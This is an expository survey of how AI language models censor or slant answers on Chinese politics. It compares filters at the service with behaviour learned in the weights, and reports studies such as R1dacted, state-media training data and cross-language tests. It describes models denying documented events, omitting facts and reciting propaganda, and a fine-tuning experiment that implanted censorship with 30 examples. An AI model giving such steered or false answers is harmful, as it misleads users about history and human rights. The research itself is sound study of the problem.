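**Different versions.** A product name may refer to a whole family of models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) separates claims about a family, a named variant and an exact set of released weights. Only the last is precise enough for *D*. Even a developer's own interface may not show which version is answering. Spörer reached the models he lists as DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 through one undated name, "deepseek-chat", and could not verify which version had answered in either run.

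Some resellers supply a different model than the one requested. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) cites an audit in which 45.8% of 24 tested endpoints (access points to a model) failed an identity check. In one case, customers who asked for GPT-5 got GLM-4-9B. An evaluator using that endpoint would have recorded a Chinese model's political answers as OpenAI's.

**Hidden system prompts.** A local copy runs without the service's system prompt unless the evaluator knows the text and adds it. Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models and checked whether statistical tests could still identify them. Two tests that compare the text of answers wrongly reported a different model in 67% and 53% of cases. Their own test, based on which of several equivalent software tools a model picks, was wrong in 7%. Added instructions can therefore change a model's wording considerably without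 changing its weights. If they also cause refusals, *D* will include those refusals along with the filter's.

Web search causes a similar problem, because it gives the model text that a local copy doesn't have. DeepSeek completed a search in about 15% of the conversations that passed its input filter, and it gave an unblocked answer in 22% of those. The search results may have led the model to write text that was then blocked, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly on more sensitive questions. Switching search off on the official service avoids the problem.

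**Compression.** Hosts often compress a model's weights, storing them at lower precision to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta released, and found detectable differences at 11. Compression, watermarks or faulty settings could have caused them. *API-TAIL* (2026) puts endpoints in a separate group if they serve heavily compressed weights, add their own system prompt or ignore the requested temperature (which controls randomness). An evaluator can apply the same checks when choosing a host, and should avoid compressing the local copy more than the service does.

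Using a model through another company's platform may replace one filter with the host's own. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure platform blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" before OpenAI's o4-mini could generate anything. The study counted this as a refusal but marked it as the provider's, so readers can still distinguish it from the model's own refusals.

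An intermediary may also forward requests to the developer, whose filter then still applies. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* queried Alibaba's Qwen3 Max through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, and still received errors on sensitive questions about Taiwan, which it attributes to filtering on the server. Evaluators also have to decide how to count such errors. Frank could test a downloaded Qwen3-8B, but several Qwen models reached through an interface returned too many errors to use. If those errors were blocks, leaving them out would make the service look more open than it was.

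### Refusals that belong to a model and a route

In Spörer's full financial benchmark, eight Chinese models made 23,736 attempts to answer questions, and 18 (0.08%) ended in lasting refusals. Fifteen came from three DeepSeek models, which refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, and the other three came from GLM-5. All 18 occurred on the developers' own interfaces. GLM-4.7, Qwen3-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 had no refusals, but Spörer could reach them only through intermediaries in this test, so their clean records may reflect the route more than the model. He therefore attributes each refusal to the combination of model and route.

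The total of 18 leaves out the 20 questions that Kimi K2.6 refused on Moonshot's interface, because the benchmark kept the answers that a proxy later supplied. The difference between the interface and the proxy is strong evidence of a filter, but neither used a local copy of the model, so the comparison only approximates *D*. Spörer also tried the proxy on questions that Kimi had already refused, and Kimi might have answered some of them on a second attempt even through Moonshot's interface. But Ablove and colleagues found that input blocks were consistent, so chance is unlikely to explain all 20.

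A passage in the supplied documents can trigger a refusal. GLM-5 and Kimi both refused financial questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose annual report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had the same problem with a guessing game that gave models up to 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs at once. Moonshot's service rejected requests because of three paragraphs, about Taiwan's navy, a purged Chinese intellectual and a detained Hong Kong activist. Z.ai, the company behind GLM, rejected the one about the activist. Potash found the paragraphs by repeatedly halving the set and resubmitting each half, which also works for any long document a filter rejects.

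A later Kimi model shows a filter and other restrictions operating together. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 factual claims critical of China, phrasing each request four ways. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests to Kimi K3, even though they were sent through OpenRouter. Kimi wrote a post that kept the claim intact in only 24% of cases, compared with 88% for uncontroversial political claims. The visible blocks account for little more than a third of the failures on claims critical of China. The rest could come from the weights or from a filter that returns an ordinary-looking reply, and only testing a local copy could separate the two. *R1dacted* found that some of DeepSeek R1's refusals persist when the model runs locally.

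## Refusals and official narratives in the weights

When an open-weight model runs outside its developer's service, any remaining restriction comes from the weights, unless the person running it has added a prompt or filter. The downloaded model may still refuse to answer a question about the June 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. It may evade the question by describing the square's architecture, describe the protests but omit the shootings, or state falsely that nobody died. It may also present the official narrative that the government acted correctly and stability followed. One reply can do several of these things.

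### DeepSeek R1 without its service

*R1dacted* is an early study of restrictions that persist in a downloaded model, and its researchers knew of no earlier case. R1, a reasoning model, normally writes out its reasoning in a marked section before it answers, but it leaves that section empty on the questions it censors. In 97.3% of these cases it then recites a stock answer favourable to China. When asked about the background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and never described the movement. In the other 2.7% it refused with a standard apology. A test that counted only explicit refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

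Slanted pretraining text could explain what R1 writes about Taiwan, but it doesn't as easily explain why R1 stops reasoning when the subject comes up. Training examples that pair sensitive questions with short approved answers would explain both. The missing reasoning is therefore indirect evidence that favours deliberate post-training over a bias learned from pretraining text.

The researchers began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent media organisation. They used these to define 96 categories of sensitive topics. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions, and the team took many more from Reddit and Twitter. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored. This left 10,030 questions in English.

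The first of these filters mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many of them asked for something harmful. A high refusal rate on that set would therefore be weak evidence of censorship about Chinese politics.

The second filter kept only questions that R1 censored, so the size of the final set, 10,030 questions, doesn't show how often R1 censors. For a rough idea, GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of the original questions, and about 89% of those passed both filters. They make up 10.3% of the final set, or about 1,033 questions. The researchers ran a fairer test with 30 new questions in each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine.

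When the team translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The set included only questions that triggered censorship in English, so these figures can't show that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi suggest that the training carried over only partly to languages it covered less.

DeepSeek's V3 model, which contributed to R1's training, gave a stock answer to 12.9% of the same questions and refused 0.5%. The researchers ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure platform, so these replies didn't pass through DeepSeek's own service. But they had chosen the questions for their effect on R1, so almost any other model would have had lower rates than R1.

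#### The distilled versions

DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. On the 10,030 English questions, these models showed censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of cases, mostly on Tiananmen. Some first wrote a little irrelevant reasoning, such as introducing themselves as DeepSeek-R1, and then refused.

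However, when Frank tested the 7-billion-parameter distilled version in Chinese, his reviewers classed 78% of its replies as party propaganda and none as accurate. *R1dacted* looked for refusals and stock answers in English, while Frank's reviewers also judged how a reply framed events, and his Chinese questions used accusatory or provocative wording. The near-zero rates in *R1dacted* therefore apply to two conspicuous forms of censorship in English, and they don't show that distillation removed all the restrictions or the official narratives.

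*R1dacted* also tested how much training it takes to create such a restriction. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus up to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. The restriction also spread to other Chinese political topics, although none of the added examples concerned them. The model also skipped its reasoning more often on science questions.

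Adding ten stock answers produced censorship of 82% of the Taiwan questions, while adding ten identical refusals produced censorship of 98.5%. A fixed sentence is probably easier to learn than an official account that has to fit each question. A developer who wants a restriction quickly may therefore start with refusals, even if steered answers suit it better later.

### Refusal and omission in fourteen models

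*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* covers more countries and languages, but does less to separate the effect of the weights from that of outside filters. The researchers asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals. Many of the models were available only through a service, so the researchers tried to infer the source of a refusal from its form. They assumed that error messages and identical replies to different questions came from a filter, and that refusals with varied wording came from the model's training.

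By this test, the two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, depend heavily on filters. They often gave preset replies, and they refused most when the question was in Russian or the person asked about was born in Russia. YandexGPT also gave many refusals that varied in wording. When asked about Hunter Biden in Russian, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and offered a search link.

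Identical wording is weaker evidence of a filter than the study assumes. The distilled DeepSeek models ran on the *R1dacted* team's own hardware, with no filter from DeepSeek, and still produced the company's standard apology almost word for word. A model that has learned one refusal sentence from many examples will repeat it. GigaChat's preset replies could have a similar origin, and only examining its weights or its network traffic could show whether they do.

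The pattern of protecting domestic figures also appears outside Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Higher refusal rates for domestic figures may reflect state pressure, but they may also reflect a company's caution about elections or lawsuits where it does business.

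To measure omissions, the researchers had another model check whether each description mentioned a person's crimes or their effect on human rights and development goals. They counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things out. Across the panel, models tended either to refuse or to omit information, and seldom did both.

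The omission rates for China rest on little data. For crimes, the models agreed on something to mention for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born people. The panel was also mostly Western, so a fact counted as essential if Western models tended to include it. Wenxiaoyan gave short answers, which leave out more in general. Anthropic's Claude also wrote briefly and had a high omission rate, which suggests that length accounts for part of the result.

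### Four models, the same questions

Frank's comparison avoids some of these problems because he ran the models from their weights and had people read the replies. The percentages below sometimes add up to more than 100 because a reply could fall into several categories.

| Model | Propaganda | Accurate | Wrong facts | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 0% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
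| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 9% | 34% | 19% | 59% | 0% |
| R1 distilled, 7B (DeepSeek) | 78% | 0% | 34% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 94% | 3% | 22% | 12% | 0% |

The 32 replies from each model cover only 16 questions. Half came from the model as released, and half came after Frank changed its internal activity as a control, which made no difference to the results. The contrast between Qwen and GLM is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table could easily disappear with other questions.

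A second reviewer coded all the replies independently. The two reviewers agreed perfectly on refusals. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 for propaganda and 0.40 for evasion. Phi's 59% for evasion is therefore the least reliable large number in the table. A vague reply can be a deliberate evasion or just a poor answer, and human readers often can't tell which.

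GLM's record shows that neither a Chinese developer nor Chinese law determines how a model's weights behave. Zhipu's reasoning model, GLM-Z1, behaved differently. It answered all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English with detailed, accurate history, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong, and many of its other answers leaned towards the party line.

#### Fewer refusals, more steering

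Frank also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score how strongly each answer followed the party line, from 1 (established facts and several perspectives) to 5 (party talking points and denial of established facts). The average excluded refusals. Four Qwen models from three generations answered the same 16 Chinese questions.

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
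| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The single refusal from Qwen2.5-7B came from an automatic count, where human reviewers had found none. Two of the answers from Qwen3.5-9B were short scripts that Gemini also rated as close to refusals. Refusals rose before they fell. If Qwen3-8B and one of the newer models were equally likely to refuse, all four refusals would still come from Qwen3-8B about one time in twenty, so the drop to zero is suggestive at best. Frank himself calls the trend suggestive, since it comes from one company.

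The high steering scores are more reliable, although Gemini is an imperfect judge. In a separate set of 96 answers, Gemini classed 43 as politically evasive and a human reader agreed on only 14. But Gemini doesn't simply give high scores to anything about China, since GLM-4 averaged 1.08 on the same questions. All the models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western countries, such as those about the Kent State shootings. Gemini's scores can therefore separate a strongly steered model from a neutral one, but the difference between 4.83 and 5.00 is too small to trust.

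### Eight questions or thirty-two

Frank then screened 46 models from 28 developers through OpenRouter. He asked each model sensitive questions about China and matching questions about other countries, and measured the gap between the two rates of censorship. Many models showed large gaps with eight questions of each kind, but most of these gaps shrank or vanished with 32. The gap fell from 88 percentage points to 9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 75 to −3 for one version of DeepSeek's V3, and from 61 to 0 for MiniMax.

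The standard error shows how much such a gap typically varies with the choice of questions. If a model censors a share *p* of the questions about China and a share *q* of the matching questions, with *n* questions of each kind, then:

standard error of the gap = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n* )

The standard error of the gap between two shares is largest when both shares are one half, which gives √(0.5/*n*). That is 25 percentage points with 8 questions and 12.5 points with 32, since four times as many questions halve the error. A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the gap could be off by almost 50 points with 8 questions and about 25 points with 32.

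Frank attributes the collapse to noise in the small sample, but the sizes of some changes suggest that noise is only part of the explanation. The standard error of the difference between the two runs is at most √(25² + 12.5²), or about 28 points. Kimi's gap fell by 79 points, nearly three times that, and the gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 to +74, more than four times that. Chance in the choice of questions would very rarely produce changes this large. The two sets of questions may have differed in kind, or OpenRouter may have sent the requests to different hosts.

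Of the 38 models with usable results, 29 had gaps of no more than 10 points. Four had gaps above 20: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38 and Meituan's model at 21. Nova isn't subject to a Chinese regulator, and Frank suggests that its training data may explain its gap. The screen accessed the models through a service, so it can't show whether ERNIE's gap comes from its weights or from a filter.

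### Larger tests from late 2026

Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a much larger test on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the company put 967 hand-picked questions on sensitive subjects to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. An automated judge rated 17% to 41% of their answers as balanced. The rest repeated official doctrine, evaded the question or were refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions and Mistral Small to 92%.

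With 967 questions, the standard error of each share is below two percentage points, so chance in which questions were chosen has little effect on the results. The choice of judge and the definition of "balanced" matter more. As Jarvis AI notes, Aleph Alpha gains from results like these because it sells AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to foreign suppliers, but it has published its method and sample answers for others to check.

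DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, while other models more often answered with the party line. Qwen 3.6 gave a fairly balanced account of censorship in the United States, then ended by defending how China governs the internet. The question hadn't mentioned China, so a keyword-based test of Chinese topics would not have included it.

Aleph Alpha also found the party line in 17% of the answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, an American model. Aleph Alpha attributes this to roughly 3,500 training examples, out of 9.3 million, that DeepSeek and Qwen models had written. The *R1dacted* experiment makes this plausible, because it needed only 30 examples. But those 30 were about 3% of the training set, while the 3,500 are about 0.04%. Nobody has yet shown that removing the 3,500 examples would remove the party line.

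A few days later, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported an analysis of Qwen, which has more than three billion downloads and is used by Airbnb and Uber. The researchers found that Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS News describes the model as "programmed for censorship" and as having "no memory" of Tiananmen Square, which are two different explanations. A model that lacks the facts about an event doesn't need programming to withhold them, and a denial alone doesn't show whether the facts are missing from the weights or the model has learned not to state them.

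*中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a report by the anoni.net community, describes a test of a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.8-27B, by the company Interpretic AI. Interpretic asked the model 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and another language model classified 98 of the answers (87%) as censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the count fell to 4, which is good evidence that the weights had produced the censorship. But Interpretic distributes the edited model, doesn't name the model that classified the answers, and mentions no human checks. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no replication by anyone else.

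The same report cites a May 2025 analysis of the open-weight Qwen3 models by SpeechMap, a public research project. The models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, less thoroughly in English, and only sometimes in Finnish. R1's censorship similarly declined from Chinese to Korean to Farsi.

The company behind a model is evidently a poor guide to how that model will answer. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, tested Zhipu's GLM as offered by the French company Mistral, and counted propaganda or refusals in 64% of its Chinese answers and 47% of its English ones. Zhipu's earlier GLM-4-9B had been mostly accurate in Frank's test, and Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, quotes an answer from GLM-5.3 Flash stating plainly that China violates human rights.

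Mendès France also tested Mistral's own model, Mistral Medium. When asked in Chinese about the camps in Xinjiang where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, the model denied in 69 of 70 answers that the camps existed. It never denied their existence in ten answers in French and English. Mistral has no obvious reason to teach its model this denial, so an official falsehood in a model's answers does not by itself show that the developer put it there. The model may have learned the denial from Chinese text or from other models' answers.

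### Why refusal counts can mislead

A refusal rate measures only how often a model declines to answer, so it can fall even as the developer controls more of the model's answers. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 sensitive questions and answers the other 60 accurately. Its developer retrains it to replace every refusal with an official narrative, and the model also starts giving that narrative on 20 questions it used to answer accurately. The refusal rate drops from 40% to zero, which could lead an evaluator to think the model is completely open, but the number of accurate answers also drops, from 60 to 40.

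The share of all questions that get an accurate answer is a better measure:

accurate share = (1 − refusal rate) × (share of the answers given that are accurate)

In the example, the first factor rises from 0.6 to 1 while the second falls from 1 to 0.4. An evaluator who counts only refusals sees the first factor improve but misses the larger drop in the second.

Steering scores can mislead in the opposite direction. Frank averaged them only over the questions a model answered, so GLM-4's score of 1.08 leaves out the three it refused. A model that refused 15 of the 16 questions and answered the other neutrally would score a perfect 1. An evaluator can avoid both errors by sorting all replies into accurate, steered, evasive and refused, and reporting the share of each.

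Users who get a refusal know that information is missing and can look elsewhere, but they may not realise that anything is wrong with a fluent answer that leaves out the shootings. Yet the refusal targets in China's national standard give developers a reason to replace refusals with such answers.

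## What the training text contributes

A model can repeat an official account even if its developer never trained it to. In learning to predict text, it picks up how often each statement follows a given question. Suppose a model learns about the June 1989 crackdown from 100 Chinese web pages, of which 60 give the official account and 40 describe the shootings. It would give the official account a probability of about 60%. If censors first delete 30 of the 40 critical pages, the probability rises to 60 out of 70, or 86%. If the state instead publishes another 100 official pages, it rises to 160 out of 200, or 80%. Doing both raises it to 160 out of 170, or 94%.

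Real models learn from far more varied text, and post-training can change how they answer. But the way a model generates text can widen an imbalance. If a service always picks the most probable continuation, the official account may appear nearly every time, even if its probability is only 60%. Neither the censors nor the publishers need contact with the developer, so the imbalance could affect American models as well as Chinese ones.

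### Official text in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in six studies, reported in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state media influence best explains all six together.

The researchers started with text they could trace to the Chinese state. It included 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from central propaganda authorities and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from archived web pages. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) shared long passages with the official articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

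The share was much higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%, while documents about football or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. The political shares matter more here because a model's answer about Xi Jinping presumably depends more on text about him than on football reports. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the official wording.

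Most matching documents shared only some passages, so a match doesn't mean that someone copied a whole article. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the threshold for a match. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%. A bigger limitation is that CulturaX is not the training set of any particular commercial model. It shows what a developer is likely to collect from the Chinese web without careful filtering.

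Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so the second study looked for phrases their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 sequences of 20 words that were especially distinctive of the official articles and gave five GPT and Claude models the first half of each. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation differed from the original by less than 40%, measured by the edits needed to turn one into the other. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a share at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

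Predictability probably isn't the main reason the models completed the slogans correctly, because the researchers estimated that the official phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases. But the models may have learned the phrases from foreign newspapers quoting Chinese speeches. Memorisation is also weak evidence of a model's stance, since a model can complete a slogan and still criticise the policy behind it.

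### Adding official text to a model

The third study gives the best evidence of cause and effect because the researchers changed the training text. They started with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data contained very little Chinese, and trained three versions of it on up to 64,000 extra Chinese documents each. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and the third on general web pages without the official text. All three then had the same post-training in English.

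The team asked each version, in Chinese, 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a model without the extra documents. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Slightly milder criticism would also count as more favourable, so this figure isn't the share of answers that praised the government.

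But some of the changes were large. When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web pages answered yes. The versions trained on news answered no. The one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country, while the one trained on unscripted news described its political system as a hybrid. None of the training examples paired sensitive questions with approved answers. The model learned the official position from news articles and applied it when answering questions.

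All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect may come from Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled coverage of similar events, which suggests that the scripts themselves matter.

The experiment can't show how much of a commercial model's slant comes from official text. The articles came late in the Llama models' training, and late examples tend to have more influence on the weights. A commercial model's training data would mix the same articles with a vast amount of other text. Waight and colleagues found similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but that experiment has the same limitation.

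### The same question in Chinese and English

The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, and they affected answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese more than answers in Spanish or Russian. Waight and colleagues therefore expected commercial models trained on official text to be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language. Nine research assistants then chose the answer that was more favourable to the country, leader or institution in question. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, for 191 questions on other subjects. When language models did the judging, the figure for questions about China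 ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. All these models are now old, but the researchers have also published replications with newer ones.

The fifth study used real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, including 822 from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models were again more favourable in Chinese, so the researchers' choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. But half of the political requests in a sample from the same ChatGPT collection asked for text to use in school essays, work tasks or similar. A model may give the official view in a Chinese school essay because it infers that the teacher expects it.

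Both studies' results might also arise because Chinese writers tend to describe their own country more favourably than foreigners do, even without state control. The results for other countries are some evidence against this. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for Britain or the United States. Friendly official coverage of China's partners would explain this better than national pride would, although ordinary Chinese writers may also view those countries favourably.

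### Thirty-seven other countries

For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, excluding China, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, as Vietnam is for Vietnamese. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, as measured by the World Press Freedom Index, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English.

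The result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Languages such as Turkmen have relatively little text online, so a few government websites might make up a large share of it. Journalists in countries with a free press also publish more criticism of their governments, which could produce part of the pattern without any propaganda elsewhere. The researchers did rule out one explanation, that models are more positive about everything in some languages. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages.

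### Comparing language with developer

Waight and colleagues mostly studied American models, so their language comparisons show little about what Chinese developers add. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) varied both the language and the developer. They took 30 issues about China from American news coverage and 30 about the United States from Chinese coverage, then asked four models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them. Each model received 36,000 requests, which combined the 60 issues with 100 templates, three framings and two languages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each response as supportive, neutral, critical or a refusal, with two degrees of support and two of criticism.

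The table combines the two degrees and gives the percentage of supportive texts, followed by the percentage of critical ones.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11 / 33 | 31 / 18 | 22 / 11 | 27 / 8 |
| Llama-3.3 | 12 / 40 | 22 / 33 | 21 / 18 | 24 / 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 / 34 | 38 / 15 | 14 / 19 | 17 / 30 |
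| Qwen-3 | 13 / 27 | 39 / 11 | 13 / 19 | 14 / 30 |

All four models wrote more supportively about China issues in Chinese. The balance of supportive over critical texts rose by an average of about 26 percentage points for the two American models and 42 for the two Chinese ones. If Chinese web text affects all the models about equally, something else must account for the difference of about 15 points, possibly post-training or a larger share of Chinese text in the Chinese models' pretraining. But the shift for GPT-4o-mini was about twice that for Llama, so these two-model averages are rough.

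On US issues, the two American models became slightly more supportive in Chinese, while the Chinese models became more critical. This result is harder to interpret because supporting an issue does not always mean supporting the country. For example, one of the US issues is closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, so a text supporting it would not be pro-American.

To compare the two influences, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If *P* and *Q* are the shares of texts in each category, and *M* is their average, then:

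JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

The result is zero when the distributions are identical. Changing the language gave an average result of 0.0663, and changing the developer's country gave 0.0559. Language mattered more for many China issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while the developer's country mattered more for most US issues. The two averages are close enough that testing other models or issues could reverse their order.

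Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, which suggests that the developer can matter a great deal.

### What a language gap leaves open

When the same model gives different answers in two languages, the cause can't be a difference in developer or weights. But the difference in answers doesn't show which stage of training produced it. A developer may have done most of its political post-training in Chinese, or the service may have a filter that reacts mainly to Chinese words.

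CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Slanted Chinese training text could contribute to this gap, but so could refusal training that used mostly Chinese examples.

Refusals can help distinguish these explanations, because ordinary web text rarely contains an assistant declining to answer. In Lim and Röttger's test, refusals on China issues rose from 0.5% in English to 3.7% in Chinese for DeepSeek, and from 1.7% to 5.3% for Qwen, but hardly changed for the American models. The extra refusals therefore probably come from something the Chinese developers or their services added, while the more favourable tone that all four models share could come from the training text.

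A language comparison also misses any slant that is the same in both languages. If a model gives the official account in 90% of its answers in Chinese and 90% in English, the gap is zero.

### Missing knowledge and withheld knowledge

A model lacks a fact if its weights don't contain enough information to produce it, however a user asks. It withholds a fact if its weights can produce it but the answer leaves it out. Censored training text can cause either. Censorship is unlikely to keep a large model from learning about an event as widely reported as the 1989 shootings. But if the only report of a small protest was a Chinese post that censors deleted within an hour, a model may never learn that the protest happened.

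A model can also withhold information without a developer's instruction. Mistral Medium denied the existence of the Xinjiang camps only in Chinese, so it evidently has the information, but its training text may make the denial more likely in that language.

A model that doesn't know a fact may include it in an answer once a document supplies it, but a model that has learned to avoid the fact may still leave it out.

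### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also limit a model deliberately by removing text from its training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company did not want its open weights to extend what the most capable models can do in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found hacking ability rose steadily as it scaled up this training. The company traced the rise to security material in its mid-training data, which a model learns from between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general coding tasks. K3 had already been pretrained, so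 any security knowledge from that stage could remain.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run any code it chose. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

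Without the removals, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from K3's. The removals prevented 9.5 points of that rise, or about a sixth. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved four in five, so it clearly kept most of the ability. That ability may have come from K3's original pretraining or from general coding practice, since understanding how a program works helps in finding its flaws. But a model can't work out a historical fact such as the name of an arrested protester from general knowledge of Chinese history.

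Removing data doesn't teach a model to refuse. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, but that it was much weaker at this than the leading models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. If K3.1 Pro likewise tries to write an exploit and fails, the failure is no evidence that it tends to avoid causing harm, though someone who finds only that it can't complete the task might mistake a gap in its training for caution.

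## Changing one feature of a question at a time

An evaluator can learn more about why a model refuses a request by giving it two versions that differ in a single respect than by comparing its refusal rate with another model's. Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, but their developers also work under different laws, train on different text, make different design choices and sell to different customers. If a Chinese model refuses 40% of a set of questions and an American one refuses 5%, the difference could come from a regulator's demand, a lack of training text about the topics, a nervous product team or any mixture of these.

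### What comparing countries can show

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026) compares models by origin and does as much as any such study to rule out other causes. They wrote 145 questions of the form "Please tell me about...", drawing on events censored on Chinese social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models, generally in 100 separate conversations each.

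When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts entirely, which made up about 8% of replies from BaiChuan and ChatGLM and about 22% from DeepSeek, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they could score. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

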